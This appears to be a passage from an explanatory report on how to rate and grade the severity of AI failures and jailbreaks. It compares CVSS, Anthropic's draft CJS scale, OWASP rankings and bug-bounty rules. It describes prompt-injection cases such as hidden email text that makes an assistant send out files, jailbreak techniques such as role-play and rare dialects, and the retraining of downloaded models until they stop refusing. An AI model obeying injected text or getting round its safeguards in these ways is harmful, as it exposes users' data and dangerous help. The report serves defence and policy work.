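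Both the technical cause and the shared behaviour in such a rule need careful limits. If the technical cause is defined too broadly, the dosing incident might include everyone harmed by one model. If the shared behaviour is defined too broadly, it could include everyone harmed by any chatbot's invented facts, from patients to lawyers who cited cases that don't exist. An incident that broad would always have the highest rating, and nobody could fix or close it. A narrower test would group only harms that one specific change could have prevented.

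The period over which injuries are counted matters just as much. Suppose a regulator requires a report when one cause injures more than 50 people. The dosing chatbot injures about one person a day, so it would pass the threshold if injuries were counted over 60 days, but not over 30.

Depending on the law, a company may prefer to count the same injuries as one incident or as hundreds. In the EU, where a single death or serious injury is reportable, grouping them could turn hundreds of reports into one. In California, where the threshold is more than 50 people in a single incident, splitting them up keeps each incident below the threshold.

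Grouping also requires deciding how small harms add up. A thousand headaches in one entry might outrank a death if the rater counts only the people affected. Who is harmed also matters. Gomez and colleagues point out that severity scales don't adjust for groups such as children or people with psychosis, for whom the same chatbot response can do much more damage.

A database could avoid much of the problem by keeping one entry per cause, with a record for each known victim. The entry would give the number of people harmed, the worst harm to any one of them, the total loss, the dates, and an estimate of how many people used the system. The billing chatbot's entry would show 1,000 customers, a worst loss of $5,000 and a total of $5 million. A consumer agency could then rank failures by total loss, and a hospital could rank them by worst injury. Neither would have to decide whether the thousand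 harms were one incident.

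## How a rating changes when there is no patch

The number of people a fault harms depends partly on how long it lasts. If the dosing chatbot injures one person a day and the company repairs it after ten days, about ten people get hurt. If nobody can repair it, it injures 365 people in the first year and more in later years.

Software severity ratings developed around flaws that someone eventually repairs. FIRST describes the usual course in its specification for CVSS 3.1, the previous version of the scale. A flaw has no patch when it becomes public, customers may use a workaround or temporary fix, and then the vendor issues an official patch. The software company Oracle tells customers who want to adjust a score over time to assume that an official fix exists.

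### Why AI flaws often outlast their fixes

Retraining can make a dangerous answer rarer but seldom rules it out. Filters work best on attacks that resemble known ones, so an attacker can try something less familiar. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) lists metaphors, rare dialects, elaborate role-play and extreme politeness.

Downloaded models are the hardest to repair. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computers. The developer can release a safer version later but can't withdraw the old copies. Old copies of ordinary software also stay in use, but the owner of a vulnerable server usually wants the patch because they would be the victim of an attack. Someone who uses a downloaded model to plan attacks has no reason to install a version that refuses. They can also leave out the developer's filters and train the model further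 until it stops refusing.

The email case is different, because a company that runs its assistant on a downloaded model would gladly replace it with a safer one. So whether a published model can be fixed depends on who holds the copy. For misuse, the rating before release matters most, because the developer can still keep the weights private at that point.

### Vassilev's proof and its limits

Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argued in a security journal in May 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The argument extends the logician Kurt Gödel's result that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

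The proof relies on there being infinitely many harmful prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless request and telling the model to ignore it. Some of these prompts are so irregular that no program of, say, a million bits or less can print them. Suppose a checker could prove this about one of them. A programmer could then write a program that searches every harmful prompt and every proof until it finds such a case, then prints the prompt. This program would need only 20 bits to store the number one million, plus a fixed set of instructions, so it would be far shorter than a million bits. It would print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is impossible. The checker can therefore never prove this about any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

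However, that statement is about the length of programs, and a filter doesn't need to prove it to recognise that a prompt is harmful. Vassilev concludes that any policy will miss some harmful prompts, but the proof doesn't show how this follows from the statement. The conclusion also can't hold for every filter, because one that blocks all prompts lets no harmful ones through.

A related result by Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, avoids both problems. They consider a model that can produce any text, and a filter that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. Such a filter exists only if an algorithm can decide, for any text, whether the policy forbids it. This is possible when the policy is a list of banned phrases, but not when it bans all programs that would take a harmful action when run.

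Real models produce outputs of limited length, so there are finitely many possible texts and a perfect filter exists in principle. But nobody could build one by checking each text. Vassilev similarly points out that Earth doesn't have the resources to test every prompt that fits into a current model.

Neither result shows how often filters fail or how expensive an attack has to be. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit for the expected loss from one use of a model:

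Expected loss ≥ chance that the user is an attacker × chance that the attack succeeds × loss from a success

If one use in 1,000 is an attack, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss from attacks is $10 per use. If a better filter cuts the success rate to 0.01%, the loss falls to 10 cents. The proofs are compatible with both figures. In its announcement of Vassilev's article, NIST therefore recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails, so that finding the next attack costs more than attackers can afford.

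Amer and colleagues also show that an exact safeguard can exist outside the model. A program that can monitor and block every action an agent takes can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions. In the email case, the company could block the assistant from sending files to anyone the user hasn't approved. The model would still follow instructions in hidden text, but the theft would fail unless the files could leave some other way. The dosing case is harder because the harm comes from giving a patient wrong information, so the safeguard would have to judge whether a sentence is wrong. A rater should therefore check whether the product has a fix, even when the model has none.

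### The metric that CVSS dropped

CVSS 3.1 had an optional metric, Remediation Level, for whether a fix existed. It was one of three multipliers that adjusted a score over time:

Adjusted score = base score × exploit maturity × remediation level × report confidence

FIRST rounds the result up to one decimal place. The table shows the formula applied to EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, which had a base score of 9.3. The other two multipliers are both 1, on the assumption that a reliable attack is widely available and the vendor has confirmed the flaw.

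| Remediation Level | Meaning | Multiplier | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | No solution exists, or nobody can apply it | 1 | 9.3, Critical |
| Workaround | Someone other than the vendor offers a solution | 0.97 | 9.1, Critical |
| Temporary Fix | The vendor offers a stopgap | 0.96 | 9.0, Critical |
| Official Fix | The vendor offers a complete solution | 0.95 | 8.9, High |

The official fix changes the band only because 9.3 is close to the boundary. The metric could lower a score by at most half a point, whereas AIVSS reduces the score by up to a third for strong defences.

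If a rater left the metric blank, FIRST's formula gave the same result as if no fix were available. The base score therefore already described an unpatched flaw, so a flaw that nobody could ever fix got no extra points and only missed the reduction given when a fix existed.

FIRST retired the Remediation Level metric in CVSS 4.0. FIRST's user guide notes that the metric's value was usually Official Fix, and Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity* gives this lack of variation as the reason for the change. The security company Hive Pro (2023) agrees that a fix doesn't measure threat, but would have moved the metric to the environmental group because a fix affects the customer's overall risk.

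Dropping a metric for the type of fix available makes sense for ordinary software, where it hardly varies, but it probably would vary among AI flaws. A hosted chatbot might have an official filter, an office assistant might have only a workaround that its customers devised, and a downloaded model in an attacker's hands would have no fix.

Version 4.0 of FIRST's CVSS specification has two related supplemental metrics. Recovery records whether a system's services come back automatically after an attack, need a person to restore them, or can't be restored by the user. Vulnerability Response Effort records how hard it is for customers to carry out the quickest available response.

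A flaw with no permanent fix can get mild ratings for both Recovery and Response Effort. In the email case, Recovery would be Automatic because the assistant never stops working, although the company can't get its secrets back. Response Effort could be Low if the company can turn off file sending in the settings.

### Unfixable flaws and irreversible harm

Other frameworks differ on whether a missing fix affects the rating:

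| Framework | What the assessor considers | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Draft CJS scale | Whether developers can mitigate the jailbreak soon | Raters may raise the level if they can't |
| NIST's SP 800-30 | Whether anyone plans to fix the flaw or knows how | Can raise the likelihood, but not the impact |
| International Health Regulations | Whether a drug or vaccine has failed | Counts as a sign of a serious event |
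| CDC's pandemic framework | How easily a virus spreads and how sick it makes people | None, because officials choose the response separately |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Whether the harm is immediate or nobody could undo it | Helps decide whether OpenAI tracks the capability |

The CDC judges how dangerous a disease is separately from whether a remedy exists. In 2009 it relaxed its advice on closing schools because most H1N1 cases were mild, although there was still no vaccine.

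OpenAI's question is about the harm, while most of the others are about the flaw or its remedy. A company might repair its email assistant within an hour of a theft but be unable to make the stolen information private again. Conversely, a chatbot might give bad advice about headaches for years without being fixed, even though each headache passes. A severity rating should account for whether harm can be undone, because a permanent injury is worse than a temporary one.

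### Should a missing fix raise the severity?

One argument for counting a missing fix in the rating is that total harm grows until the problem is repaired. By the figures for the dosing case, a repair within a month would mean about 30 injuries, and a repair after three years about 1,100. If repair time is left out, both outcomes get the same rating.

The opposing view is that a missing fix changes what people should do about a flaw, but not how much the flaw harms each victim. Suppose a company's two faulty chatbots each give away $10,000 a day in wrong refunds. An engineer can repair one of them completely in a day. Nobody can repair the other, but a day's work on a filter would halve its losses.

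An engineer with one free day should start with the repairable chatbot, because fixing it saves $10,000 a day, while adding the filter to the other chatbot saves only $5,000. A manager deciding whether to keep the chatbots running should worry more about the one that can't be repaired, because it would still lose about $1.8 million a year with the filter. The lack of a fix makes that chatbot a lower priority for the engineer but a higher one for the manager, so they need separate scores.

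This example is a reason to record whether a fix is available in a separate field. CERT/CC already does this for software. Its reference material for SSVC, the decision-tree method, includes *Remediation Level*, which turns the retired CVSS metric into a separate question. A team can use the answer to choose a response without changing the severity score. An estimate of how long the flaw will last would be more useful, because the team could multiply it by the daily harm.

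The best argument for CJS's approach is that a higher level brings a faster response. When a jailbreak exploits what Anthropic calls "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch", senior staff may need to restrict access at once. But an outsider who sees only the final level can't tell whether raters set it high because the output was very dangerous or because they had no mitigation. If Anthropic published the reason next to the level, it could avoid this confusion and keep the faster response.

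### What a 99% fix does to a rating

In over 99% of cases, Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak technique that Amazon reported. Resilient Cyber reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation verified this figure. Anthropic reports only that the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The classifier probably made no difference to the CJS level, because the Amazon jailbreak would already have been at CJS-0.

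Suppose a jailbreak gives expert-level help on the first try, and a new classifier then blocks 99% of attempts. The capability gain stays the same, because a successful attempt is as useful to the attacker as before. The score for ease of weaponization should fall if the attacker now needs many retries. Raters would also have one less reason to raise the final level, because a mitigation now exists.

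How far the ease score should fall depends on what happens in the other 1% of cases. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker needs about 100 tries on average, and the developer can search the blocked tries for signs of misuse. But if the classifier always misses one wording, anyone who learns it succeeds every time. The developer would have to repeat the same prompts many times to find out which is true. Anthropic adds that when Fable 5 does answer, it may give too little detail to help an attacker, in which case fewer than 1% of attempts would produce useful help.

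The older scales can't easily describe a fix like a classifier that stops 99% of attempts. CVSS 3.1 distinguishes workarounds, temporary fixes and official fixes. The classifier would be more official than a workaround and less complete than an official fix, but "temporary" would be an odd label if the company kept it for years. On CVSS 4.0, Attack Complexity is High if the attacker must get past a defence, whether that defence stops half of all attempts or nearly all of them. An AIVSS rater would have to decide whether stopping 99% of attempts counts as a partial defence or a strong one.

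None of these ratings includes the drawbacks of the fix, such as the extra harmless requests that the new classifier blocks. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests, so blocking them may not deny an attacker much. Amer and colleagues warn that a filter can also create danger by withholding information that people need to recognise a threat or find a remedy.

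A developer may later loosen a filter so that it blocks fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company began with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses. Every such change could let an old attack through again, so raters who give credit for a filter should record which version they tested.

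### Closing a report that has no patch

A software team can close a report once it has released a patch that removes the flaw. CERT/CC defines a fix as official only if the vendor eliminates the vulnerability or provides an upgrade without it. A jailbreak may never have such a fix, since Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Anthropic accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The company promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class. The programme's announcement does not define when a report is finished. Resilient Cyber advises organisations to accept jailbreaks as a permanent feature of AI systems and to sort them by severity, as they do with software flaws.

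A developer could close the report on a particular technique while keeping the underlying weakness on record. It would have to state a test for closing the report. For example, if 300 independent attempts with varied wordings all fail, the developer can be about 95% confident that the technique works less than 1% of the time on wordings like those. The developer could repeat the test after retraining the model or changing the filter, and reopen the report if the technique worked again.

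Some flaws could be closed completely without changing the model. If a program outside the email assistant checked every recipient and the files had no other way out, the company could close the report on the theft, even though the assistant would still follow instructions hidden in an email.

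## Whether raters agree and whether ratings change decisions

If people rate the same flaw differently, the deadline for repairing it depends on who rates it. Researchers have tested how well raters agree on ordinary software flaws, but the evidence for AI failures comes from much smaller trials.

### How consistently people use CVSS

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to each score four of eight common software flaws using version 3.1. The researchers focused their analysis of agreement on three metrics that experienced users had said often caused arguments. In the last column of the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

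| What happens | What the rater decides | How people split | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A victim's Chrome browser loads hostile code | Attack Vector: Network or Local | 70% Network, 30% Local | 0.33 |
| A victim opens a hostile file in Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector: Network or Local | 40% Network, 60% Local | 0.21 |
| An attacker intercepts traffic | Attack Vector: Network or Adjacent | 60% Network, nearly 30% Adjacent | 0.75 |
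| A website runs hostile code when a victim clicks a bad link | User Interaction: Required or None | 76% Required, 24% None | 0.25 |
| A website runs hostile code whenever someone visits a page | User Interaction: Required or None | 58% Required, 42% None | 0.02 |
| Damage may spread to other systems (five flaws) | Scope: Unchanged or Changed | About 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The traffic example scores much higher than the others only because Network and Adjacent are next to each other on the scale, so choosing the wrong one counts as a small error.

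The website that attacks every visitor raises the same problem as the email case. FIRST's published examples count the visit as user interaction, but 42% of participants didn't. Such a flaw, if it needs no account, spreads damage to other systems and causes low losses of confidentiality and integrity, scores 6.1 (Medium) if the visit counts as user interaction and 7.2 (High) if it doesn't.

Participants rated Scope as Changed or Unchanged in nearly the same proportions whichever answer was correct, so many were probably answering out of habit. One participant compared asking ten people about Scope to "10 coin tosses". CVSS 4.0 has since replaced Scope with separate questions about losses in other systems, and has split required user interaction into passive and active. These changes may help, but the study predates them.

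Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity band. Of the 118 repeated scores, 51 (43%) were in a different band. Twenty-seven went up and 24 went down, so participants hadn't become consistently stricter or more lenient.

Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring did better, but 30% of participants had never read them. One participant worked backwards from a Low score, choosing Physical for Attack Vector (the attacker must touch the machine) to force that result. A vector string lets critics see a rater's choices, but in that case it would record a reason the rater didn't believe.

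The study by Wunder and colleagues probably overstates disagreement in the scores that companies publish. It concentrated on troublesome metrics, and participants scored alone, although more than half say colleagues always or often review their scores at work. However, the study left out the metrics for losses, because those depend heavily on how an organisation uses the software. The severity of AI failures depends on the same kind of context, so people rating it could disagree even more.

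### Two experts, eight models and ten incidents

MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to rate harm, much as Mansour Bahar and Wazan used three models to rate their 56 attacks. In a June 2026 pilot, the MIT AI Risk Initiative compared eight models with two experts on ten incidents. It chose one incident from each of seven risk areas and a second from each of the three most common. The experts used the same reports and instructions as the models. They classified the incidents separately, then resolved their differences to reach a consensus.

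MIT measured agreement on ranked scales with a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and that counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Before their discussion, the experts' agreement was only 0.31 on the severity of harm, based on 100 ratings (ten types of harm for each incident), and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act. The table shows the models' results with the original instructions.

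| Category | What the rater decides | Models compared with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | How serious each type of harm was | Several did as well or better |
| EU AI Act level | Which legal tier of risk applies | Much worse, with four of the eight below chance |
| Cause | When the problem arose and whether anyone intended it | All did better |
| Domain | Which of seven areas of risk applies | Most did about as well |
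| Subdomain | Which of 24 narrower risks applies | Some fell short by about one incident |

A model that matches the experts on severity has therefore met a low standard. The comparison also favours the models, because MIT compared each model with the consensus but compared the experts with each other. A consensus is usually easier to agree with than one person's first answer, since discussion removes some individual mistakes.

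MIT warns that language models' ratings can cluster in a narrow part of a scale, but it gives no figures for this in the pilot. Of the models' mistakes on the EU levels, 43% were too high and 57% were too low.

To improve those ratings, MIT had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' level of agreement in every category. It also repeated its own answers 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the least consistent model, Claude Haiku 4.5. But MIT developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so they may work less well on new ones. MIT plans a larger study that holds some incidents back for checking, and intends to reclassify the whole database. If the old incidents weren't reclassified, a change of model could look like a change in the harm AI does.

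### When votes and records disagree

Raters can also agree and be wrong. OWASP (2026) checked experts' opinions against records of real events for its latest list of the ten biggest security risks in applications built on language models. Earlier editions ranked risks by practitioners' judgement. This time, according to ReversingLabs, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for its software classifiers to sort.

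The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. OWASP's reason was that one unusual year of data shouldn't overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes where the two agreed and where they didn't:

| Risk | Votes and incidents | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the incidents | 1 | 1 |
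| Disclosure of sensitive information | Close agreement | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (an AI system with too much power to act) | Close agreement | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top in the incidents | 9 | 7 |

Practitioners worried far more about prompt injection, as in the email case, than about misinformation, which includes the dosing case, but misinformation appeared far more often in the records.

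OWASP attributes the first gap to security teams that "fight injection hard", so few successful attacks reach a public database (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). That is plausible, but a low count could also mean that few attackers try, or that victims don't notice the theft. Each explanation would lead to a different decision about spending on defences. Companies could help distinguish these explanations by publishing how many attempts they block, and how often attacks succeed against products with weak defences.

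OWASP argues that misinformation has become more dangerous because other software now acts on wrong answers. Invicti gives the example of an AI assistant that invents a flaw in a company's code and reports it as critical, so an engineer spends three hours looking for it. A successful prompt injection could do more harm by exposing a company's files. Each would add one to a count of incidents, so the count is better evidence of frequency than of severity.

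The counts also depend on which databases are used. Vulnerability databases are more likely to record an attack on an office assistant than a wrong answer to a patient, so adding more reports from a harm database would probably raise misinformation's rank. Checking the vote against any outside record is still an improvement. In OWASP's September announcement, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, says the evidence helped to "sharpen how we prioritize risk" (OWASP, 2026).

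### How companies grade reports

Outside researchers who find a flaw in an AI product usually report it to the developer, often through a bug bounty, and the developer's staff decide whether it counts and how serious it is.

Microsoft published a severity scale for AI flaws in 2023, and *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* presented it as a way to make the company's assessments clearer to outsiders. Under the current version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection Critical if it can steal another user's data without any action by that user, and Important if the user must click on something. The email case would be Critical if the assistant sends the files by itself. For attacks that extract information from a model, the rating depends on how confidential the information is. Reconstructing records from the training data is Important if they are confidential and Low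 if they are public.

Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of harmful content. It decides only whether a report is in scope, considering the depth of the answer, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the system. The dosing error doesn't fit any of the listed categories well. The closest, "information integrity", covers false or misleading content created with intent to deceive, and the chatbot's mistake involves no such intent. Microsoft says the list isn't exhaustive, so it could still investigate, but the report would have no severity rating to give it priority over a complaint about bad language.

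SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the reward programme Google announced in October 2025 excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. Google's earlier rules excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools. Google (2023) gave the example of a chatbot answering a harmful question when the answer was already online. This exclusion resembles the zero-gain rule in Anthropic's draft CJS scale, which appeared three years later.

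OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* applies a similar test. It excludes jailbreaks that only make a model rude or produce information that is easy to find with a search engine. Outside its listed categories, it may reward a report of a flaw that leads directly to user harm, provided there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". SecurityWeek reports that the top reward, $7,500, is for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear suggestions for a remedy.

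Those conditions help OpenAI's staff act on reports, but they could exclude some serious failures. A researcher could consistently reproduce the dosing error if the chatbot were always wrong about one drug, but not if it erred at random. Requiring a discrete remedy could also rule out flaws that no one knows how to fix.

For biological weapons, OpenAI uses a fixed test instead of a general severity scale. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The *Bio Bug Bounty* has since become a permanent private programme, covering GPT-5.6 and later models, with a top reward of $50,000. A fixed test leaves little room for disagreement about a complete success, but it is less useful for a partial one, such as a prompt that defeats four questions, because the reward is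 then at OpenAI's discretion.

Anthropic's reporting rules differ by type of danger, according to Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS. Its bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons requires researchers to be accepted and to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement. Researchers may also tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's action against Fable 5, not to the severity of the risks.

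### Rating unsafe outputs for a customer

Companies that handle reports for many customers face the same problem with harmful content. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) describes how Intigriti, a bug-bounty platform, handles it. Intigriti uses CVSS when confidential data leaks, such as when someone tricks a shop's chatbot into revealing another shopper's order. For unsafe outputs, it works with each customer to write a separate table based on the outcomes that customer most wants to avoid.

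Barlow argues that the damage an output does can vary greatly with where it appears. Hateful text in an advertisement for a children's book would be far worse for a publisher than the same text on an internal page. A bank and an entertainment company could also need different ratings for the same fault. Barlow would base payments on how severe and repeatable the harm is and how many people might encounter it, regardless of how clever the jailbreak was. That is sensible, since attackers can use a crude jailbreak at least as easily as a clever one.

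However, custom tables make it harder to compare ratings between companies. They also let the customer decide what counts as harm. Barlow includes harm to users, but describes Intigriti's table as reflecting what a finding would have cost the customer. A company could then rate an embarrassing joke above a wrong dose if the joke would lose it more business. Intigriti sells this service, and Barlow offers no evidence that separate raters using one of its tables would agree.

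### The dispute over self-grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by rubrics that outsiders can't see. They say developers have a reason to grade them low, because a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. A report that one developer treats as an emergency might barely interest another. Non-disclosure agreements prevent researchers from challenging the grade in public, and may prevent them from warning other developers whose models have the same weakness.

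Some reports never receive a severity rating. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but the only reply was automated. Fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from responding, because a written record of a danger could later help someone prove negligence, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that this explains the lack of response.

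Google argues that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers reports made through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's reporting tools and found that they could report a particular bad answer but not describe a method of attack. They accept that publishing a jailbreak too early could help attackers, but object to secrecy agreements that still apply after the developer has fixed the problem.

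Their account of how the programmes work is credible, since both have reported jailbreaks to developers. It is weaker on whether developers systematically grade too low, because they don't compare the grades different labs gave the same jailbreak. Secrecy makes that comparison difficult, which supports their case for publishing more.

Under one proposal, each developer would publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply. Researchers could appeal to an independent expert, and a developer that overruled the expert would need its leadership's approval and would have to include the decision in published statistics. The draft CJS scale is a start on a shared rubric. Resilient Cyber notes that Anthropic explicitly modelled the idea on CVSS.

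Publishing a rubric won't by itself make people agree. The rules for CVSS have been public for years, yet users still split almost evenly on some basic choices. Before adopting a jailbreak scale, developers could have raters at several companies score the same 50 reports separately, then rewrite the questions that cause the most disagreement.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them on one scale and notify every affected developer at the same time. Researchers could publish after developers had a limited time to make repairs. CERT/CC has coordinated reports of software flaws similarly since 1988. A clearinghouse could also help when three labs each excuse a jailbreak because their rivals' models give the same output, since it would see all three reports.

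Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to FLARE-AI, a free tool with public code that a group from six American universities launched in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws directly to CERT/CC. The project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to cooperate. It gives researchers somewhere to send reports, but developers would still have to agree on how to grade them.

### From a rating to a decision

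People do consult severity ratings. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 59% of participants used CVSS to help decide what to fix first. Only 55% used the optional scores that adjust for current threats or local conditions, although 70% wanted to adjust the base score with at least one of them. Some organisations therefore seem to use a less suitable score than their analysts would choose. In bug bounties, a higher rating usually means a larger payment.

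None of this shows that people would have acted differently without the rating. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic concluded that Amazon's jailbreak was minor but still trained a new classifier to block it. Government pressure probably mattered more than the flaw's severity.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to publish the severity of jailbreaks and the time each developer takes to fix them. Those figures would show whether developers fix high-rated jailbreaks sooner, but engineers might do that even without ratings because the danger is obvious. A company could test the effect of ratings by giving several teams the same 20 reports and randomly changing the severity ratings on some of them. If teams put a report higher on their repair lists when it was labelled High rather than Medium, the label itself would be affecting their decisions.
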